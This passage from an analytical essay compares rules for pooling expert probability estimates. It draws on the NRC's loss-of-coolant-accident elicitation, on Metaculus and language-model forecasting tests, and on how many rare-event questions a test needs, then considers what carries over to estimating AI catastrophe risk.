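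| Choice tested | Largest change in a pooled mean frequency |
|---|---|
| Widening the ranges of panelists who seemed overconfident, by the method the study adopted | 1.9 times |
| Treating the most confident panelists' 90% ranges as 60% ranges | 5.3 times |
| Assuming that different components fail independently | none |
| Pooling pipes and other components separately, then adding | usually less than 2 times |
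| Using the arithmetic mean | 41 times |

The study concluded that its results were most sensitive to the pooling method. The stage at which the analysts pooled mattered less than it did for Carlsmith's premises, partly because they added frequencies instead of multiplying probabilities.

A test that treated every panelist's 90% range as a 50% range had an even larger effect. For breaks of more than 3 inches in pressurized water reactors, it raised three of the nine mean estimates above 1 in 100 per year. Those three estimates alone make the arithmetic mean at least 50 times higher. The analysts rejected this adjustment because operating experience did not support such high frequencies.

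### The same answers under different rules

Annual frequencies this low are almost equal to the corresponding probabilities and odds, so the geometric mean here is effectively the geometric mean of odds. The table gives the mean number of breaks per million reactor-years for plants about 25 years old, using the overconfidence adjustment the study adopted.

| Reactor and minimum break size | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean or mixture | Ratio |
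|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, ½ inch | 650 | 1,400 | 2.2 |
| Boiling water, 7 inches | 7.3 | 260 | 36 |
| Boiling water, 41 inches | 0.0063 | 0.056 | 8.9 |
| Pressurized water, ½ inch | 7,300 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Pressurized water, 7 inches | 1.6 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Pressurized water, 31 inches | 0.029 | 1.5 | 52 |

The arithmetic mean and the mixture share a column because the mean of an equally weighted mixture is always the average of the experts' means, but their percentiles differ. Each of the nine panelists has a ninth of the weight, and at least half of that, or 5.6% of the total, lies at or above the panelist's midpoint. Because 5.6% is more than 5%, the mixture's 95th percentile can't be below any panelist's midpoint, just as a linear pool can't be below any one of the weighted probabilities it adds up. For the largest breaks in pressurized water reactors, Panelist A's midpoint was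 above everyone else's upper bound, so the mixture's 95th percentile had to be at least as high as A's midpoint.

The factor of 36 comes mainly from Panelist C, who expected corrosion to crack the large recirculation pipes of boiling water reactors and thought that a failing pipe would open into a large break without first having a small one. C therefore considered a 7-inch break nearly as likely as a half-inch one. C's estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, which falls by only about a third between breaks of 1⅞ inches and 7 inches, while the geometric mean falls by a factor of 18.

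The two averages also move in opposite directions as boiling water reactors age from 25 to 40 years. For 7-inch breaks, the geometric mean rises from 7.3 to 9.4 per million reactor-years, while the arithmetic mean falls from 260 to 140. Panelist C's estimate must have fallen enough to outweigh any increases in the others'. Similarly, in repeated surveys of AI risk, a linear pool could fall because one very worried expert became less worried, even though most of the panel became more worried.

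Even an extremely low estimate sometimes had only a modest effect on the geometric mean. For the largest breaks in pressurized water reactors, Panelist J's midpoint was about 1/2,500 of the next lowest, but replacing it with the next lowest would raise the geometric mean of the nine midpoints by a factor of only about 2.4, the ninth root of 2,500. For the largest breaks in boiling water reactors, however, two very low estimates pulled the geometric mean down to about a fifth of the median.

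### The dispute over the geometric mean

The analysts chose the geometric mean so that one panelist's extremely high or low value would not dominate the results, according to Greene (2005) in *Public Workshop on “Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process”*. Greene also reports that reviewers had commented more on the pooling method than on anything else in the draft.

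The Commission's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was among the critics. In *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter to the Commission's chairman, it objected that the study averaged the panelists' medians and 95th percentiles separately. Earlier studies had averaged the experts' whole probability distributions, which gives a mixture, including NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five plants, and NUREG/CR-6372, a 1997 guide to estimating earthquake hazards.

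The committee also criticized the draft for listing several sets of results without guidance on which to use. It thought this placed "an extraordinary burden" on users who knew little about pooling expert opinion, and asked for a single distribution representing what the expert community knew.

The analysts then calculated the mixture. In its second letter, *Revised Draft NUREG Report “Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies”* (2005), the committee observed that the geometric version was less conservative, meaning it gave lower estimates of the danger. But the committee acknowledged that experts had no agreed method for pooling, and it supported releasing the draft for public comment. It suggested choosing a break size larger than any that the sensitivity analyses gave at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. Anyone who chose a smaller size would have to justify it.

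The two sides were still arguing in November 2007, according to the transcript of an NRC meeting (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee*, 2007). Robert Tregoning, who co-wrote the study, said the team had wanted best estimates and took these to be near the middle of the group's opinion. His co-author Lee Abramson added that, in past elicitations, estimates in the middle of the group had usually been closer to the truth than those at the edge. The subcommittee's chairman, George Apostolakis, called the preference for the middle "a matter of aesthetics" and pointed out that NUREG-1150 had used the arithmetic mean.

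Being less conservative does not by itself make an estimate wrong. The committee had a better argument in the Commission's own criterion, which specified the break size with a given *mean* frequency. On the mixture reading, that is the arithmetic mean. This reading suits Panelist C's high estimates because they came from a specific theory of how pipes fail, and that theory is either roughly right or wrong.

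The analysts' best defense is that the individual means were unreliable. Each panelist gave only a midpoint and two bounds, so the analysts had to assume a curve to calculate a mean. A few answers had an upper bound 1,000 times the midpoint, and for a bound that high, two plausible curves gave means that differed by a factor of 28. With a full lognormal curve, the mean would be about 6,800 times the midpoint, well above the panelist's own upper bound. The analysts cut off the top of the curve to prevent this. But the panelists with the widest ranges still have great influence on an arithmetic mean, and some of that influence comes from a part of the curve they never described.

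### From frequencies to a pipe size

The final report included the main table the committee wanted, but used the geometric mean for it instead of the mixture the committee preferred. It described the result as a reasonable representation of the panel's knowledge. It also published the alternatives and did not recommend any one set of estimates for every use, on the grounds that users could best judge what suited their application.

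The choice of average affected the transition break size less than the ratios suggest. The next table applies the criterion of 1 in 100,000 per year to the study's adjusted mean frequencies, using a power law to interpolate between its break sizes.

| Mean frequency used | Boiling water reactor | Pressurized water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 5.9 inches | 3.6 inches |
| Upper confidence limit of the geometric mean | 15.3 inches | 7.0 inches |
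| Arithmetic mean | 15.5 inches | 6.8 inches |

The arithmetic mean gives a break size about two to three times as large as the geometric mean does, even though the frequencies at 7 inches differ by factors of 36 and 6. Frequencies fall steeply as the break gets larger, so a modest increase in size offsets a large difference in frequency.

The middle row allows for how much a panel this small could differ from a larger group of similar experts. It gives nearly the same pipe sizes as the arithmetic mean. This is partly a coincidence, but it shows that an official who preferred the geometric mean and wanted a margin for disagreement could have chosen almost the same pipe size as one who preferred the arithmetic mean.

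The staff who wrote the rule took a similar approach. Tregoning told the subcommittee that they had considered the variation between pooling methods and chosen a reasonably conservative size. Apostolakis said they had added margins beyond the most conservative estimate. But the committee had already advised against issuing the rule in its existing form, and by late 2007 the Commission had lowered the rule's priority and asked for more backup protection.

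### The operating record

Analysts can check at least some of the pipe estimates against events, unlike estimates of AI catastrophe. The record up to 2006 implied about 550 small breaks per million reactor-years in boiling water reactors and 3,600 in pressurized water reactors. The geometric means of the estimates were 650 and 7,300, while the arithmetic means were 1,400 and 10,000.

This favors the geometric mean only weakly, in part because the check works best where the choice of average makes the least difference. Many panelists had also started from operating experience when estimating small breaks, so some agreement with it was to be expected. For pressurized water reactors, part of the remaining gap reflected a new form of cracking that the panelists expected to cause more failures than it had in the past.

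The operating times in Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, allow a tougher check. From 1988 to 2007, US pressurized water reactors ran for about 1,310 calendar reactor-years, assuming that they operated 90% of the time. Over that period, the arithmetic mean implies about 3.9 breaks of more than 1⅝ inches, and the geometric mean about 0.8. None occurred, an outcome with a probability of only about 2% if the expected number was 3.9, and 43% if it was 0.8.

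A mixture is harder to refute than this suggests, because only one of the panelists' rates has to be right, and most of them may be consistent with a record of no breaks. The record is evidence mainly against the highest estimates, unless the experts who gave them have good reason to think conditions have worsened.

For 7-inch breaks in boiling water reactors, the record gives almost no evidence about which average is more accurate, even though the two differ by a factor of 36. The arithmetic mean implies about 0.17 breaks over the same two decades and the geometric mean about 0.005, so a period without a break was very likely under either.

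Even counting small breaks takes some judgment. In 1991 a leak at one pressurized water reactor averaged about 80 gallons per minute, below the small-break threshold of 100, but briefly reached 130. The elicitation study counted the leak as a break, while the database used by Eide and colleagues did not. Counting it would triple their estimate based on operating experience alone.

### How later risk models used the estimates

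Eide and colleagues proposed new inputs for the Commission's standard computer models of accident risk at US plants. They used the geometric means because these models are meant to use typical values, and the arithmetic means mostly reflect the highest individual estimates. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice for a typical value, but not for calculating expected losses.

Eide and colleagues then updated some of the estimates with more recent experience. They used only the years 2004 to 2007, because the panel's answers already reflected what its members knew up to about 2003, and including earlier years would have counted the same evidence twice. Pressurized water reactors had no small breaks from 2004 to 2007, which lowered the estimated frequency of such breaks from 1,960 to 854 per million years of reactor operation.

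The definition of the event also affected the estimate. Eide and colleagues had not decided whether a "large" break in a pressurized water reactor should start at 6 inches or 3 inches. Starting at 6 inches gave 2.7 breaks per million years of operation, while starting at 3 inches gave 17.8, or 6.6 times as many. That ratio is slightly larger than the ratio between the two averages for 7-inch breaks in the same reactors. Surveys that define an AI catastrophe differently could differ as much because of their definitions as because of their pooling rules.

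### What carries over to AI

The Commission's staff could calculate the break size under each pooling rule and then choose a larger one, which gave them a measurable safety margin. An analyst of AI risk can also report the result under several rules, and some decisions will be the same under all of them. But few AI safeguards have a scale like pipe diameter, on which the analyst could calculate how much extra protection is needed to cover a given difference in estimated frequency.

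Cracks and leaks can also warn of pipe breaks, and many panelists regarded their number as a good guide to how likely a type of damage was to cause a break. Engineers understand how a crack grows into a leak and a leak into a break, so they can learn about large failures from small ones. AI incidents can similarly provide information about individual steps toward harm, such as how often an attacker gets from one computer to another. Estimating how many incidents of a given kind should precede a loss of control over AI systems is much harder, because experts disagree about how the incidents and the loss of control would be connected.

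Reactors also produce evidence quickly because many run at once. Suppose eight of nine experts put the annual chance of a break at 0.09% per reactor and the ninth puts it at 2%. The linear pool is 0.30%. From 2004 to 2007, US pressurized water reactors accumulated about 280 reactor-years, over which the ninth expert's estimate implies between five and six breaks. If none occurred, Raiffa's method would remove nearly all of that expert's weight, and the pool would fall to about 0.09%.

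We have only one world to observe, so each calendar year adds only one year of evidence about global AI catastrophes. If two experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, four years without one lower the linear pool only from 5.05% to 4.0%.

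## Testing the rules on questions that have resolved

Researchers can't measure a pooling rule's accuracy on AI catastrophes, but they can measure it on ordinary forecasting questions. Participants in forecasting tournaments have answered hundreds of questions about elections, conflicts and company announcements whose outcomes are now known. Pooling those forecasts under each rule shows which rule came closest to the actual outcomes.

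### How to score a rule

The researcher takes a resolved question, collects the forecasts people made before a cutoff date, pools them and grades the result as though a single forecaster had given it. The rule's score is the average grade over all the questions. For a pooled probability *F*, the two usual grades are:

| Score | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − *F*)² | *F*² |
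| Logarithmic | −ln *F* | −ln(1 − *F*) |

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Both scores are proper, so no rule has a better expected score than one that returns the true probabilities. A rule that always returned 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693.

Counting how often the pooled figure falls on the right side of 50% is a cruder test. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of two sources that answer 30% and 80%. The linear pool gives 55%, the geometric mean of odds 57%, and multiplying the odds 63%. All three are above 50%, so they score the same on this test.

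The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A rule that returns 0.1% for an event that then happens scores 6.9 on that question. If it returns zero, the penalty is infinite, and the rule's average score is infinite too, however good its other forecasts are.

On many questions the choice of rule barely affects either score. For the four answers of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, if the event happens, the linear pool has a Brier score of 0.331 and the geometric mean of odds has a score of 0.334.

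### Geopolitics and general knowledge

Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical events and found that their extremized average of the log-odds beat several widely used alternatives. According to one summary, the plain geometric mean of odds also had a better Brier score than the linear pool and the median, though it did worse than some more complex methods. The study has only 69 test cases for comparing the rules, however many people made the forecasts. Critics say the best extremizing factor was chosen with hindsight, but Satopää and colleagues consider their formula robust against overfitting because it has only one adjustable parameter.

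*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) reports a larger gain from correcting each person's forecasts for over- or underconfidence and then averaging the log-odds. Compared with simple averaging, this method improved the Brier score by 26.7% and did better on 86% of the problems. Because it makes two changes at once, the 26.7% doesn't measure the effect of averaging log-odds alone.

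An older experiment, reported in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (Seaver, 1978), found no significant overall difference between the two averages. Seaver asked ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, 100 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. The experiment used a quadratic score on which higher is better and always answering 50% earns 0.5. Before the groups discussed the questions, the linear pool scored 0.562 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.570. After discussion, the linear pool scored 0.577 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.557.

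Multiplying the members' odds, as if each had independent evidence, scored 0.495 before discussion and 0.449 afterwards. Both scores are worse than answering 50% every time. Seaver also tried extremizing factors from 1 to 10 on the answers given before discussion, and a factor of 1 scored best. The group members probably knew much the same things.

### The Metaculus comparisons

The most detailed comparison uses 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The typical question had 78 forecasters. The analyst scored each rule twice, first giving more weight to recent forecasts and then weighting all forecasts equally.

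| Pooling rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
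| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the linear pool on both scores, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores more than changing the rule did. A linear pool that favored recent forecasts did better than a geometric mean of odds that didn't.

The geometric mean of the probabilities performed best when it was not scaled to make the chances of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. Without that scaling, it always gives a lower figure than the geometric mean of odds unless all the forecasts are the same. The lower figure helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of the interesting event in a question. When the analysts swapped "yes" and "no" in every question, this rule did much worse. In a later rerun, it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds even with the original wording.

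Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score when recent forecasts had more weight, but it made the logarithmic score clearly worse. The two scores can disagree because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For example, extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 2.5 turns a pooled 10% into 0.41%. If the event doesn't happen, both scores improve a little. If it does, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.99, while the logarithmic penalty rises from 2.3 to 5.5. If the true chance is 4%, extremizing improves the expected Brier score but worsens the expected logarithmic score.

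A smaller extremizing factor, 1.55, worked better, lowering the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.350 on a slightly larger set of 899 questions. The worst-case factor derived by Neyman and Roughgarden did about as well from a starting point of 50%. From a starting point of 36%, the share of the questions that had resolved "yes", it lowered the score to 0.340. But the analyst chose 1.55 because it did well on these questions, and could only calculate the 36% after they had resolved. In a fairer test, each factor was chosen using the previous 100 questions. Over about 200 recent questions, the results were almost the same as those of the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. By the site's own measure, its forecasts had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, which left less for extremizing to correct.

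Underconfidence also explains much of why the linear pool scored poorly. With its own best factor, 1.6, its logarithmic score improved from 0.392 to 0.355, which cut its deficit to the geometric mean of odds from 0.022 to 0.005. On these questions, the geometric mean of odds did better largely because it gives more extreme probabilities, and much less because it averages on a better scale.

### Tests with language models

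Tests with language models agree only partly with the Metaculus ranking. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, pools ten forecasts per question. The trimmed mean had a Brier score of 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, and the ordinary average did about as well. The linear pool and the median also had similar Brier scores on Metaculus.

The evidence on extremizing is again mixed. The same system matched superforecasters after Platt scaling, which in its simplest form pushes forecasts away from 50%. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) extremized averaged language model forecasts by a fixed factor of √3, and their Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less coherent. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error on this test rose by 61%.

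Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used past questions to learn each model's weight. They divided 70 language model forecasters into 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 groups, a linear pool of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Douven in which formulas trained on forecasts from fifteen language models did better than the classical pooling rules. As on Metaculus, choosing the weights well seems to matter at least as much as choosing the scale.

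Some of these results have little to do with human experts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) had one language model answer each of 965 questions five times. Taking the median of the five answers improved the model's Brier score from 0.1665 to 0.1627 and its logarithmic score from 0.517 to 0.505. Answers from one model differ mostly by chance, so the median removes noise without adding much knowledge.

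*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a practical reason for averaging log-odds. Its system records a failed run as 50%, which shifts the log-odds average less than the linear pool. If four runs return 95% and the fifth fails, the linear pool falls by nine percentage points and the log-odds average by only about four. The difference is larger for rare events. With four runs at 1% and one failure, the linear pool is 10.8% and the log-odds average is about 2.5%. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds if the 50% means "no answer", but not if it is an expert's actual estimate.

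### Few tested forecasts are below 1%

Most of these questions have probabilities in the range where the rules give nearly the same result. In one simulation of ten-person panels whose answers were mostly between 10% and 90%, the two averages usually differed by at most three percentage points.

The data also leave out very small answers. The Metaculus analysis used a scale from 1% to 99%. In the geopolitical data described in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which cover 166 events, people gave probabilities to two decimal places, so they could answer 0.00 or 0.01 but nothing in between. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which tests pooled language models on 113 Metaculus questions, raises any pooled figure below 5% to 5% to keep the logarithmic score finite. Doing the same for Carlsmith's twelve reviewers would raise both their median (2.75%) and their geometric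 mean of odds (1.28%) to 5%.

Calibration checks can be just as coarse. Peng and colleagues sort forecasts into ten equal bands and compare the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The lowest band covers 0% to 10%, so it groups forecasts of 0.001% with forecasts of 9%.

### How many rare questions a test needs

Suppose that, on a set of rare questions, one rule always returns 1% and another always returns 0.1%, and that 1% is correct. When an event happens, the first rule's logarithmic score is better by ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. When it doesn't, the second rule's is better by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905. The correct rule's expected advantage per question is

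0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141

The advantage is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Adding it up over independent questions gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes are if 1% is right than if 0.1% is. A likelihood ratio of 20 is reasonably strong evidence, and its logarithm is 2.996. Dividing that by the advantage per question, 0.0141, gives about 213 questions.

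If 0.1% is correct instead, its expected advantage is smaller:

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067

That means the test needs about 445 questions. Each time the probabilities being compared fall by another factor of ten, the number of questions needed grows about tenfold. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 2,100 questions if the higher figure is right and 4,500 if the lower one is.

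These are averages, and when events are this rare, chance can move the results far from them. If 1% is correct, 213 questions will produce about two events on average. There is a 12% chance that they produce none, in which case the results would favor the wrong rule by about seven to one. There is only a 36% chance that the likelihood ratio after 213 questions favors the correct rule by at least 20 to one.

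By the same arithmetic, the evidence is much stronger on ordinary questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the linear pool by 0.022 nats per question on Metaculus. If the 847 questions were independent, that would give a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 million. Some of the questions are related, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the result is unlikely to be luck.

A test also needs fewer questions when the rules' estimates are further apart and one of them is fairly high. For Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, the linear pool was 16.8% and the geometric mean of odds was 1.28%. If those were the only two candidates, 10 to 22 independent questions of the same kind would be enough to tell which was right. But this test can't be run, because there aren't ten independent chances to observe whether AI systems permanently take power from humanity.

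Writing more questions about AI catastrophes would not solve this. If AI progress stalls, hundreds of such questions could all resolve "no" for the same reason, and together they would provide little more evidence than one.

### What the Brier score misses

Choosing the right score matters too. The table shows how much each expected score worsens when a forecast differs from the true chance.

| True chance | Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic |
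|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

On the Brier score, the expected penalty for answering 45% when the true probability is 50% is about thirty times the penalty for answering 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. On the logarithmic score, the first penalty is only about a third of the second.

A rule can therefore have the better Brier score while being off by a factor of ten on every rare question. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary questions and 10 rare ones, each with a true chance of 1%. One rule gives 1% for each rare question, and the other gives 0.1%. The second rule still has the better expected score overall if its Brier score on the ordinary questions is better by an average of just 0.00001.

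The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to estimate small probabilities carefully. The geopolitical forecasters in *Probability aggregation in time-series* knew that their Brier scores would determine their leaderboard positions. Someone who thought an event had a 0.1% chance but entered 1% would expect their score on that question to worsen by only 0.000081.

Seaver describes an early case in which the choice of measure probably changed the result. Two studies had compared ways of running group discussions. One measured errors in likelihood ratios and found clear differences, while the other scored probabilities and found almost none. Fischer, who wrote the second study, suggested that large differences in likelihood ratios can become small when converted to probabilities, especially near 0% and 100%.

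### Does a good record count for anything?

Someone who prefers the geometric mean of odds can reply that an analyst has to choose some rule, and that the geometric mean has performed better than the linear pool on hundreds of questions, under both scores. Nobody has shown that the ranking reverses for rare events, so on this view, anyone who wants to use a rule with a worse record should have to justify it.

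This reply is somewhat convincing, especially if the rule performs better because of general human habits. For example, people who know a lot may tend to give more extreme answers on every subject, and averaging log-odds gives those answers more influence.

Tammet and colleagues show in simulations that the correct pooling rule depends on how the sources are related. A rule's record on resolved questions therefore depends partly on how the forecasters on those questions were related. People forecasting next month's news mostly share a view of how the world works and differ in what they have noticed. Experts on AI catastrophes may disagree about how the world works, so a rule that did well on news questions may not suit their estimates.

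The direction of the correction may not carry over either. Switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds lowers the estimate when most of a panel's answers are near zero, but correcting for underconfidence should raise an estimate that starts very low.

An analyst can give the record some weight without treating it as decisive. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the ranking carries over to AI catastrophes, and would otherwise weight the two averages equally. They would then give 80% weight to the geometric mean of odds and 20% to the linear pool. If one of the two figures for Carlsmith's reviewers is right, the overall probability is 0.8 × 1.28% + 0.2 × 16.8%, or about 4.4%. More than three quarters of that comes from the linear pool.

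### Partial tests

Questions about the early steps toward harm can provide evidence much faster than questions about whole catastrophes. Telling a 50% chance from a 5% chance takes about four independent questions if 50% is right and six if 5% is, far fewer than telling 1% from 0.1%, which also differ by a factor of ten. Analysts could pool forecasts of whether a known criminal group will adopt an AI tool within a year, or whether it will get past a particular kind of defense, and score the results. These tests are more useful for setting performance weights than for choosing between the two averages, which often nearly agree on single steps. They also can't cover the later steps, because a question about what happens after a pathogen's release never resolves if nobody releases one.

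Rare events in other fields have probabilities closer to the right range. A panel could estimate the chance that each of several hundred banks will fail next year, or that particular dams will overflow. A quicker test uses rates that are already known but unfamiliar to the panel. If records show that 0.4% of some type of machine fails each year, the analyst can compare each rule's pooled figure with 0.4% instead of waiting for failures. A few dozen such rates could show whether the linear pool or the geometric mean of odds tends to be closer when experts' answers span several orders of magnitude. The panel should have few relevant statistics, because experts who can start from a good base rate will disagree less than experts on AI do.

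Language models could answer thousands of such questions. ForecastBench, the source of the questions that Peng and colleagues used, also includes questions about combinations of events, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities. If two independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance of both is 0.25%, so combining unlikely events can produce questions about rare outcomes that resolve within weeks. Many combinations would share the same events, so a thousand questions would provide far fewer independent tests. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, in which case the best rule for pooling their forecasts could work poorly for experts from different fields, such as a virologist and a security engineer.
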